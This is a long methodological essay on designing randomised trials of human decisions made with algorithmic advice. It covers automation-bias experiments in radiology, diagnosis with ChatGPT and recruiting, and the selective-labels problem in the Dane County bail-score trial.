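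Suppose that following the algorithm instead of their own judgement would raise judges' detention rate by 30 percentage points. Suppose also that judges follow the algorithm in 60 percent of disagreements when they see scores on every case, and in 40 percent when they see scores on half the cases. Showing scores on every case would then raise the detention rate by 18 points, but the trial's estimate would be 12. In Raji and Liu's notation, this 6-point shortfall is *aρ*/2, where *a* is the rise in the chance of following advice between no exposure and full exposure (here 0.4) and *ρ* is the average gap between recommended and usual decisions (here 0.3).

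The trial can also overestimate the effect. If judges can act on only so many warnings, they will follow a smaller share of them when every case carries a score. In a third model, judges lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes. Raji and Liu simulated these behaviours with data from the Dane County bail trial and found that assigning the scores differently among judges could change the estimated effect up to tenfold for one group of defendants, and hardly at all for another. The simulation assumes these behaviours rather than testing for them, so it shows only how sensitive the estimate could be.

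Researchers can miss this kind of spillover even when they test for it. The Dane County test reshuffled which cases came with a score but kept the overall share of cases with scores the same, so it could not detect a reaction to that share. A trial can detect such a reaction only if it varies the share between people, for example by giving some people advice on every case and others on half.

### Parallel groups, crossovers and stepped starts

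In a *parallel* trial, each person or site stays in one group throughout. Researchers observe both groups over the same months, so a change in the law or a flu season affects them equally. However, half the participants never use the tool, so researchers learn nothing about how they would work with it.

In a *crossover* trial, each participant works one period with the tool and one without, in random order, so people are compared with themselves. This design needs far fewer participants, provided that using the tool doesn't affect how people work after it is removed. Researchers often put a break between the periods, but a break long enough for people to forget particular cases may not undo a habit or a rule they have learned. If the two orders give different results, it is safest to analyse only the first period, which turns the study into a parallel trial with half the data.

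A *stepped-wedge* trial introduces the tool at different sites on randomly chosen dates until every site has it. It suits an organisation that has already decided to adopt the tool but cannot install it everywhere at once. Because the share of assisted cases grows during the trial, the analysis can confuse a general trend with the tool's effect unless it compares sites with and without the tool in the same period. This comparison is possible only until the last site starts using the tool.

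Trends over time can be large. In the kidney trial, which took place during the COVID pandemic, 26.8 percent of control patients had one of the bad outcomes the researchers counted, compared with 16.8 percent of similar patients in earlier records. A simple before-and-after comparison could have led researchers to blame the alerts for a ten-percentage-point rise that happened without them.

### What 274 trials did

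Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, published from January 2023 to June 2026, that compared assisted with unassisted decisions. Of these, 206 took place in laboratories or used written cases (vignettes), and 68 took place in the field. More than half were in medicine.

Researchers randomised decision-makers in 189 trials, single decisions in 52, and groups of decision-makers in 11. Another 21 trials did not randomise the tool, and had participants do each task first without it and then with it. This design counts any improvement from a second look as an effect of the tool. Of the 189 trials that randomised decision-makers, 124 used parallel groups and 65 used crossovers. Only two trials used a stepped wedge.

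In all 274 trials, at least some participants used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 were used to examine how its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the algorithm was removed. Most trials were also short, with a median of 28 decisions per person, fewer than many radiologists make in a day, so their results mostly describe beginners.

These counts are approximate. The researchers used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to search for papers, screen them and extract the data, and one person then checked the result. She removed 43 of the 289 papers that Elicit had accepted. She also corrected the unit of randomisation 64 times, the trial design 95 times and the entry on repeated use 36 times. The errors on repeated use went in both directions, so they probably did not distort the total much. She did not check the papers that Elicit had rejected, so the review may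 have missed some eligible trials.

### Four effects of repeated use

"The effect of the tool" is ambiguous if people change as they use it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore define four effects at a given point *t* in a person's sequence of cases. Write $Y_t(\text{past}, \text{now})$ for the average result at that point. The first entry is 1 if people had advice on all their earlier cases and 0 if they had it on none. The second is 1 if they have advice on the present case and 0 if they don't. In an example with invented figures, accuracy is 80 percent for people who have never had the tool, 84 for people using it for the first time, 82 for people who have always had it, and 77 for people who have just lost it.

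| Effect | Definition | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | $\tau_t = Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ | Constant use against no use at all | 82 − 80 = +2 |
| Immediate | $\delta_t = Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)$ | First use against no use | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Habituation | $\Delta_t = Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1)$ | Constant use against first use | 82 − 84 = −2 |
| Skilling | $\lambda_t = Y_t(1,0) - Y_t(0,0)$ | Working without the tool after constant use, against never having had it | 77 − 80 = −3 |

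The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Most organisations want to know this total before adopting a tool, but knowing the two parts helps them decide what to do next. If a tool harms at first and helps later, people need practice before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, as in the example, people may have begun to accept everything or to ignore everything. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Organisations could also check the correction rate and the harmful-override rate, which both fall if people defer to the tool more and rise if they disregard it more.

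The split also separates the effect of habit from other changes over time. Suppose the global effect falls from +4 points in the first month to +2 in the sixth. If people who start in the sixth month still gain 4 points, those who started earlier have changed through using the tool. If the new starters gain only 2, the cause is probably outside the tool, such as a different mix of cases.

In the same example, a crossover can also mislead. People who begin with the tool score 82 with it and then 77 without it, an apparent gain of 5 points. People who begin without it score 80 and then 82 once they are used to the tool, a gain of 2. The average is 3.5 points, although permanent use would add only 2. The average overstates the benefit because the first group's 5 points include the skill they lost by using the tool.

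### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* to estimate all four effects. Researchers randomly assign decision-makers to have the tool throughout, never have it, gain it at staggered times and keep it, or start with it and lose it at staggered times.

At each point, the global effect is the difference between people who have had the tool on every case so far and people who have had it on none. The immediate effect is the difference between those who start using it at that moment and those still waiting, and habituation is the difference between long-term users and new starters. The skilling effect is the difference between those who have just lost the tool and those who have never had it. These comparisons work only if decision-makers do not influence each other and the algorithm stays the same throughout.

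This design gives less precise estimates than a parallel trial. With five time points, it needs ten groups. If 20 people are divided equally among them, the estimate of the global effect uses 16 people at the second time point but only 4 at the last. A parallel trial would use all 20 at every time point. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case error, but they too recommend the parallel design when there are few decision-makers.

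Randomising cases gives more precise estimates than the double wedge but can be badly biased. One of Wang and Baiocchi's models has people defer more and more to the algorithm, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial that randomises cases, the error in the estimated global effect approaches

$$-(1-p)(2a-1)\beta,$$

where *p* is the share of cases with advice, *a* is the algorithm's accuracy and *β* is how much constant exposure raises the chance of following it. With advice on half the cases, an algorithm that is right 90 percent of the time and a *β* of 0.2, the trial underestimates the gain in accuracy by 8 percentage points. If people instead follow the algorithm less after each mistake they notice, with a *β* of −0.2, the trial overestimates the gain by 0.8 points.

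Even so, a biased estimate that varies little can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one that varies a lot. In simulations of growing deference, the double wedge had the smaller typical error only above about 175 decision-makers when *β* was 0.2, and above about 3,700 when *β* was 0.05. The median trial in the review had 89. The full design probably requires too many decision-makers for an organisation of ordinary size.

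A less demanding compromise would be to run a parallel trial and, in its last period, switch the tool on for a random half of the control group and off for a random half of the treatment group. Comparing the resulting four groups would allow researchers to estimate all four effects, but only for that period.

### How many cases and how many people

Suppose reviewers are right in 80 percent of cases and an agency wants to detect a rise to 84 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants *80 percent power*, an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These two choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. If all cases are independent, each group needs

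$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.84 \times 0.16)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}443 \text{ cases.}$$

Results from cases that the same person decides are not independent. Some reviewers make more errors than others, so the fiftieth case from one person adds less information than the first case from somebody new. If each person decides *m* cases and the correlation between results from the same person is *r*, a trial that randomises people needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many cases as it would if the results were independent. This multiplier is called the *design effect*. With 50 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, it is 3.45, so the agency needs about 4,980 cases and 100 people in each group.

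| Cases per person | Design effect | Cases per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.20 | about 3,170 | 127 |
| 50 | 3.45 | about 4,980 | 100 |
| 200 | 10.95 | about 15,800 | about 80 |

Extending the trial so that each person decides more cases soon adds little precision. The trial needs at least about 72 people per group, however many cases each person decides. It must still last long enough for habits to form, so the agency may need the extra cases anyway.

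Randomising sites requires even more people. If each site has ten people with 50 cases each, and results from different people at the same site have a correlation of just 0.01, the design effect rises to 7.95. Each group then needs 23 sites and 230 people. If the tool helps everyone about equally, randomising cases would need only about 55 people in all, which is why researchers accept the risk of spillover.

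Under the same assumptions, a parallel trial with the review's medians of 89 people and 28 decisions each could reliably detect only a gain of about 6 points or more. "No significant effect" in a trial of that size does not rule out a gain that many agencies would welcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* limits the false-alarm risk for new causal claims to 0.5 percent, a much stricter threshold that would require about 70 percent more cases.

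The correlation is the figure planners are most likely to guess wrong. If it were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the agency would need about 170 people per group instead of 100. Planners can estimate it before the trial begins from a period of silent deployment, which records many decisions by each person on live cases, as long as someone also establishes the right answers.

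## Testing reviewers with right and wrong advice

A good algorithm makes few mistakes, so reviewers in a trial on live cases get few chances to correct one. If the algorithm errs in 5 percent of cases, 1,000 reviewed decisions include only about 50 wrong recommendations, which may be on cases that are harder than the rest for people as well as the algorithm. Researchers can avoid both problems by controlling when the advice is wrong. They take cases with known answers, give some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, and compare the decisions. They measure the correction rate from responses to the wrong advice and the harmful-override rate from responses to the right advice.

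### Building the experiment

The researcher first needs cases whose correct answers do not depend on the algorithm's output. These can be hard to find. Recruiters, for example, seldom learn how good the applicants they rejected were. To test recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built job applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematics. He told the recruiters to choose on mathematical ability alone, so he could mark every decision right or wrong.

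If the errors in the advice are absurd, the experiment tests only whether participants read it, and if nothing in the case file contradicts the errors, participants can only guess. The most realistic errors are the tool's own, recorded during a period of silent deployment. Researchers who have to invent errors can ask specialists for mistakes that a competent colleague might make. Each case should come with wrong advice for some participants and right advice for others. Otherwise, a low correction rate may only mean that the cases with errors were hard. Presenting the cases in random order makes it difficult to guess which ones contain errors. Researchers use past or invented cases so that nobody treats a patient based on false advice. Planted cases in routine work need similar protection.

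Recording each person's answer before and after the advice also helps. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell a doctor who spotted an error in the advice from one who ignored the advice and happened to be right. People may cling to an answer they have committed to, as Schoeffer and colleagues warned, so a researcher can ask a random half of the participants for a first answer and check whether the two halves make different final decisions. Asking for a probability as well as a decision helps distinguish a judge who believes a wrong score from one who thinks the risk is low but detains the defendant anyway.

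### How common the errors should be

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Figures like these are enough to calculate both rates for each group, and the formula given earlier uses those rates to show how much the radiologists raise or lower the accuracy of the suggestions.

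| Radiologists | Correction rate | Harmful-override rate | Change in accuracy with 30% wrong | Change in accuracy with 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | −8.3 points | −18.3 points |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | −5.7 points | −16.5 points |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | +1.3 points | −14.5 points |

The very experienced radiologists slightly improve on suggestions that are wrong 30 percent of the time. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong 5 percent of the time, their answers would be 14.5 percentage points less accurate than the tool's. These losses probably look larger than they would in a yes-or-no task, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can be off by one category.

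Reviewers would probably behave differently too. People tend to over-rely on tools that are seldom wrong, so a correction rate measured when 30 percent of the advice is wrong is likely to be too high for a tool that errs in 5 percent of cases.

Researchers use high shares of wrong advice because studying rare errors takes many cases. If 22 doctors each see three wrong recommendations, they have 66 chances to correct an error. At an error rate of 5 percent, 66 chances would take 1,320 cases. One compromise is to randomly assign reviewers to groups with different shares, say 5, 15 and 30 percent, and see whether the correction rate falls as errors become rarer.

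### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran two trials with doctors who had trained in the use of AI. The first, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in the summer of 2025. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. Every doctor could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70 percent did. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

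Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), allots one point for each plausible diagnosis and up to two each for the evidence for and against it, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

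Only half of the second group's cases contained an error. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted difference on the flawed cases was about 23 points, twice the overall difference, and the second group still got the top diagnosis right in roughly 62 percent of the flawed cases. Some of these doctors never looked at the advice, so the 62 percent doesn't measure how often doctors corrected it. By the same reasoning, a tool that made such errors in 5 percent of cases would lower diagnostic accuracy by about one point on average, or more if doctors then checked it less.

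Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, rather than of ChatGPT's advice in particular. The design can't rule this out, because both groups could read ChatGPT's advice and no one got the same errors from a textbook or a colleague.

The trial also had no group without advice, so the 11.6-point difference combines any benefit of the right advice with any harm from the wrong advice. If unaided doctors would have averaged 73 percent, the flawed set did no net harm and the whole difference is a benefit of error-free advice. The whole difference is harm if they would have averaged 85 percent. A trial could separate the benefit from the harm, and test whether the source of wrong advice matters, with four groups: no advice, right advice, wrong advice from an AI, and the same wrong advice from a named colleague.

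Other research does suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its baseline. This supports the claim that wrong advice does harm, but it does not show that people trust a machine's errors more than a colleague's. For a hospital deciding whether to install the tool, the distinction hardly matters, because an accepted error harms patients whatever made the doctor accept it. It matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy, because if any confident text misleads doctors, training them to distrust AI in particular will leave much of the problem unsolved.

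### Better advice and less checking

Dell'Acqua varied the overall quality of the advice and told participants how accurate it was. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned them to work without an algorithm or with one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, so the analysis uses only the other 32. It also excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

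Recruiters with an algorithm did better on average than recruiters without one, but those with the 75 percent algorithm did better than those with the 85 percent one. The 75 percent group also spent longer on each application, clicked through more of it and followed the recommendation less often. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of that group's advantage.

The evidence that worse advice led to better decisions is weaker than this summary suggests. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, but not on a plain count of right and wrong decisions. So the two groups may have differed mainly in how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

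Dell’Acqua explains the pattern with a model. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, who can always find the right answer by checking, at a cost *C*. After seeing the algorithm's signal, the recruiter believes that the applicant is good enough with probability *P*. Checking is worth the effort only if

$$C \le P \le 1-C.$$

A more accurate algorithm moves *P* closer to 0 or 1, so fewer applications are worth checking. Suppose that half the applicants are good enough and *C* is 0.1. If the algorithm alone is right 75 percent of the time, the recruiter accepts 20 percent of recommendations unchecked, and 1.0 percent of final decisions are wrong. If it is right 87.5 percent of the time, the recruiter accepts 59 percent unchecked, and the error rate rises to 1.6 percent. But if *C* is 0.2, the same improvement in the algorithm lowers the error rate from 4.0 to 3.7 percent. In this model,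 better advice can therefore either raise or lower the error rate.

In the model, the recruiter deliberately skips checks when the effort outweighs his reward, so an employer who loses more from a bad hire than he does could raise the bonus for accuracy instead of buying a worse algorithm. The employer should also compare both groups' results with those of the better algorithm alone. The model's most doubtful assumption is that a person who checks always finds the right answer. It implies that underestimating the algorithm never makes decisions worse, which is false wherever the algorithm is more accurate than the person.

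### Radiologists who give the algorithm too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether professional radiologists saw the AI's prediction and whether they saw contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not, which the researchers attribute to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

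Let *h* be the doctor's own reading and *a* the AI's. Someone who updates correctly multiplies the odds of disease based on *h* by a factor for *a*:

$$\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid h,a)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid h,a)}=\frac{P(\text{disease}\mid h)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid h)}\times\frac{P(a\mid \text{disease},h)}{P(a\mid \text{healthy},h)}.$$

The last factor includes *h* because the doctor and the AI read the same image and may be misled by the same shadow. A doctor who treats the two readings as independent leaves *h* out of that factor. A doctor who gives the AI too little weight moves the factor towards 1, where it has no effect.

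In an invented example, 100 patients have a disease and 100 do not. The doctor correctly diagnoses 70 patients in each group and the AI correctly diagnoses 80, and they tend to be wrong about the same patients.

| Who reports disease | Patients with disease | Patients without | Actual chance of disease | Chance if the doctor assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | 15 | 81% | 90% |
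| Only the AI | 15 | 5 | 75% | 63% |
| Only the doctor | 5 | 15 | 25% | 37% |
| Neither | 15 | 65 | 19% | 10% |

Assuming independence makes the doctor too confident when the AI agrees with her and too reluctant to defer when it disagrees. When only the AI reports disease, she estimates the patient's risk at 63 percent, but it is actually 75 percent. If she also gives the AI only half its weight, by replacing a factor of 4 with its square root, her estimate falls to 46 percent and she overrides a recommendation that is right three times in four.

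*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also reports evidence of this underweighting, which researchers call *automation neglect*. This finding is compatible with the mammogram experiment, where most radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions. People can give advice too little weight on average and still accept many errors if they cannot tell which recommendations deserve weight. The setting may also matter, since Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten right suggestions in a row.

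Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI. Whether hospitals need to divide cases this way depends on how well the available remedies work.

### Remedies and their measured effects

One remedy is to show people how confident they should be in each recommendation. In their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put errors into three. A randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families, with a matching traffic light.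 This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The researchers call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gives doctors new information, because three other models have in effect reviewed the advice. Those models may catch errors that researchers planted more easily than errors that language models make by themselves and often share, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary use. Because the doctors saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The combined score also doesn't show whether the doctors corrected more errors, kept more right advice, or both.

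Explanations have a weaker record. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can raise clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour's team showed clinicians predictions from a systematically biased model. The clinicians were right in 61.7 percent of cases without explanations and 63.9 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even in the used-car experiment, where accuracy rose, the explanations did not help people catch errors.

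A hospital can also ask doctors to commit to a view before they see the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. However, a trial comparing the two orders shows that less deference does not always mean better decisions.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 American doctors to diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and criticised the diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving their own and 43 to answer first. The AI-first group scored 85 percent. The doctor-first group averaged 75 percent on their first answers, using only conventional resources, and 82 percent after seeing the AI's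 analysis. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 and the trial had only enough doctors to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. This doesn't show that AI-first is safer, because GPT-4 scored well and the researchers planted no errors, so an order that encourages deference would tend to raise scores. If three of six recommendations were wrong, the ranking could reverse.

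The first answers also show how often advice made things worse. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors in the doctor-first group scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the case a second time rather than from the AI.

Another problem with letting the doctor go first was that the doctor's answer appeared to influence GPT-4's output. The researchers compared the answers in 58 of the cases. The AI's analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3 percent of cases when the AI went first, and in 48 percent when the doctor went first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, so the software should complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

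### When an override has a cost of its own

These remedies mostly try to improve what people believe about a case. But a judge can hold the right belief and still follow a wrong recommendation, because releasing a man against the algorithm's advice will look especially bad if he then commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model such a judge. Let $c_I$ be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble and $c_{II}$ the cost of releasing someone who does. The best rule is to release anyone whose risk is at most

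$$p^*=\frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}}.$$

Now suppose that the judge feels an extra cost $\Delta_{II}$ when the algorithm recommended detention, the judge released the man anyway and he caused trouble. After a recommendation to detain, the threshold falls to

$$p^{\text{detain}}=\frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_{II}}.$$

If a wrongful detention counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful release as a loss of 4, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 20 percent or less. If the algorithm recommends detention and the judge feels an extra personal loss of 5 for a wrongful release against that advice, the threshold falls to 10 percent. A judge who puts a man's risk at 15 percent after considering the algorithm's advice will then detain him, although release is the better decision. If the algorithm instead recommends release and the judge feels an extra loss of 1 for a wrongful detention against that advice,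 the threshold rises to 33 percent, and the judge will release some people who should stay in jail.

A clearer explanation or a better confidence score would not change this decision, since the judge's belief was right. McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing when the algorithm gives advice. If judges are reluctant to overrule one kind of recommendation, the algorithm should make that recommendation less often. It can also give no recommendation in the cases where it is least certain. This leaves some information unused, but it lets the judge use what the lawyers and the defendant have said in court without appearing to defy anyone.

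This is a theory, and how much fear of blame affects reviewers in a real court or clinic has to be measured. An experiment can estimate the effect by asking participants for a probability alongside each decision, and telling a random half of them that a supervisor will see every override that turns out badly. If this half gives similar probabilities to the other half but overrides less, the difference comes from fear of blame. Few laboratory participants face an inquiry or a newspaper headline over a wrong answer, so laboratory experiments may overstate correction rates in court.

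## Measuring accuracy when the decision hides the outcome

Researchers who plant errors in test cases know the right answer to each one, but a bail court can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases him. If he stays in jail until trial, nobody can know what he would have done. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Lenders have the same problem, since they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Courts can count new arrests but not new crimes, so "reoffending" in these studies means being arrested again.

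Ordinary accuracy figures are misleading when the decision hides the outcome. A judge who releases only the ten safest-looking people out of 1,000 will probably make no visible mistakes, however many harmless people she jails. Selective labels also prevent a court from calculating both the correction rate and the harmful-override rate. The court can learn whether a judge was right to override a recommendation to detain, but not whether she was right to override a recommendation to release.

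### Measuring a change without knowing the level

Ben-Michael and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) show that a court can measure how much a risk score changes the number of errors, even though it cannot count all of them. To do this, the court has to randomise whether the judge sees the score. Each arm of the experiment contains the false negatives and false positives defined earlier, as well as *true negatives*, who go free and do not reoffend, and *true positives*, who are in jail but would have reoffended if released.

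The court can count true and false negatives. It cannot separate true from false positives, because it knows only how many people it detained.

True negatives and false positives together make up everyone who would not reoffend if released. Because chance decides which cases come with a score, the share of such people is the same in both arms of the trial, apart from random variation. Let TN and FP be the shares of true negatives and false positives, with the subscript 1 for cases with the score and 0 for cases without it. Then

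$$TN_1 + FP_1 = TN_0 + FP_0,$$

and therefore

$$FP_1 - FP_0 = -(TN_1 - TN_0).$$

If judges with the score release more harmless people, they must be detaining fewer of them. The change in total error is therefore the change in false negatives minus the change in true negatives, and the court can observe both. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the court multiplies the change in true negatives by the loss ratio ℓ before subtracting it.

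Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases. Without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 140 reoffend. With the score, they release 720, of whom 138 reoffend.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended (false negatives) | 140 | 138 | −2 |
| Released and did not reoffend (true negatives) | 560 | 582 | +22 |
| Detained but would not have reoffended (false positives) | unknown | unknown | −22 |
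| All errors | unknown | unknown | −24 |

When judges see the score, false negatives fall by 0.2 percentage points, false positives by 2.2 and total error by 2.4. The level of error remains almost unknown, because judges without the score detained 300 people, and anywhere from 22 to all 300 of them might have been harmless. The total error rate with the score could therefore be anywhere from 13.8 to 41.6 percent, but across that whole range it is 2.4 points lower than without the score.

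Random variation can still put more people who would not reoffend in one arm than the other. To allow for this, an analyst can give each case a value of +1 if the person goes free and reoffends, −1 if the person goes free and does not, and 0 if the person stays in jail. The difference between the two arms' averages is the change in total error. In the example, the 95 percent confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 3.9, so a trial of this size could not show that the score helped.

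Detecting a fall of 2.4 points with 80 percent power would take about 14,200 cases per arm. If the court could see every error, and about a quarter of its decisions were wrong, roughly 4,900 would be enough. A court can still detect a change in accuracy when some outcomes are hidden, but it needs about three times as many cases.

### What the method assumes

The equation requires that judges be shown the score at random. In Dane County, court staff numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge a printout of the score only if the number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one arm of the experiment.

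The score must also affect defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision. Suppose a judge tells a man she is releasing that a computer rates him as high risk, and the warning keeps him out of trouble. With warnings like this, more people in the score arm would behave well if released, and the two sides of the equation would no longer be equal. Dane County judges could also attach conditions to a release, such as supervision or drug testing, but Ben-Michael and colleagues leave these conditions out of their analysis. If the score led judges to impose them more often, the terms of release would differ between the arms, and the equation would fail for the same reason.

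The method also assumes no spillover between cases, the problem that Raji and Liu simulated. To make this assumption more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues included only each person's first arrest in the study. A judge's memory of someone's earlier score therefore can't affect the result, but the judge may still have learned from other people's scores how the algorithm tends to rate a record.

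Keeping only first arrests also leaves out many of the people a bail court worries about most. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) report in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* that 968 of the 4,445 arrestees in a larger Dane County dataset had at least two cases, and 315 had at least three. They warn that results from first cases may not apply to everyone the court sees.

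### Why the score alone can only be bounded

The trial had no arm in which the score alone decided, but researchers know its recommendation for every case. Where the judge and the score agree, they make the same errors, which cancel out when the two are compared. The comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree, and the court can see the outcome in some of those.

Suppose that in the 1,000 cases without the score, judges released 100 people they would have detained if they had followed it. Thirty of them reoffended. Following the score would have avoided those 30 errors but detained 70 people who did not reoffend, a net increase of 40 errors.

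The judges also detained 50 people whom the score would have released, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. If none would have reoffended, the score would have avoided 50 of the judges' errors and made 10 fewer errors than they did overall. If all of them would have reoffended, the score would have made 50 errors that the judges avoided, and 90 more overall. The score alone could therefore be anything from 1 percentage point more accurate than the judges to 9 points less accurate.

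The other arm of the trial narrows this range. The score recommends release for 650 people in each arm. Judges without the score released 600 of them, of whom 110 reoffended and 490 did not. Judges who saw the score released 630, of whom 112 reoffended and 518 did not. Since the arms are alike, at least 112 of the 650 people in the arm without the score would reoffend if released, and at least 518 would not. That leaves 20 outcomes unknown instead of 50. The score alone is now between 0.6 points better and 3.4 points worse than the judges.

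More generally, the width of the range is (1 + ℓ) times the share of cases still in doubt. The range is narrow if judges seldom detain people whom the score would release, and it can be narrow enough to show whether the judges or the score does better. Researchers can apply the same calculation to any algorithm that they can run on the recorded cases, even if no judge saw its output.

### The Dane County trial

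The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions now give to judges. According to an interim report by Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, scientists funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built the PSA from past data on arrests and missed court dates. It rates a defendant's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime on six-point scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. It uses nine inputs, age and eight facts about criminal history, and does not use race or gender. Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation.

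In Dane County, the choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which differs somewhat from the choice between jail and release. Some people pay cash bail and go home, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority wants to hold them. The hidden outcome is therefore what a person given cash bail would have done if given a signature bond instead.

In the interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and judges imposed it in about 25 percent. Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but hardly changed how often they imposed cash bail, so it mainly changed which people were given cash bail.

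Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy. Counts that Imai, Jiang and colleagues published earlier for the same cases illustrate the calculation for new crime:

| Result | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

With the PSA, false negatives are 1.1 points lower and false positives 0.7 points lower, so total error is about 1.7 points lower, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by adjusting for age, charges and criminal record, and they call their estimates relatively precise. Even so, a trial of this size would probably not detect an improvement of two or three points. They also used a revised version of the data, in which 18 percent of people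 were recorded as missing court, down from 29 percent in the earlier version. Such a large revision is a good reason to be cautious about the interim results.

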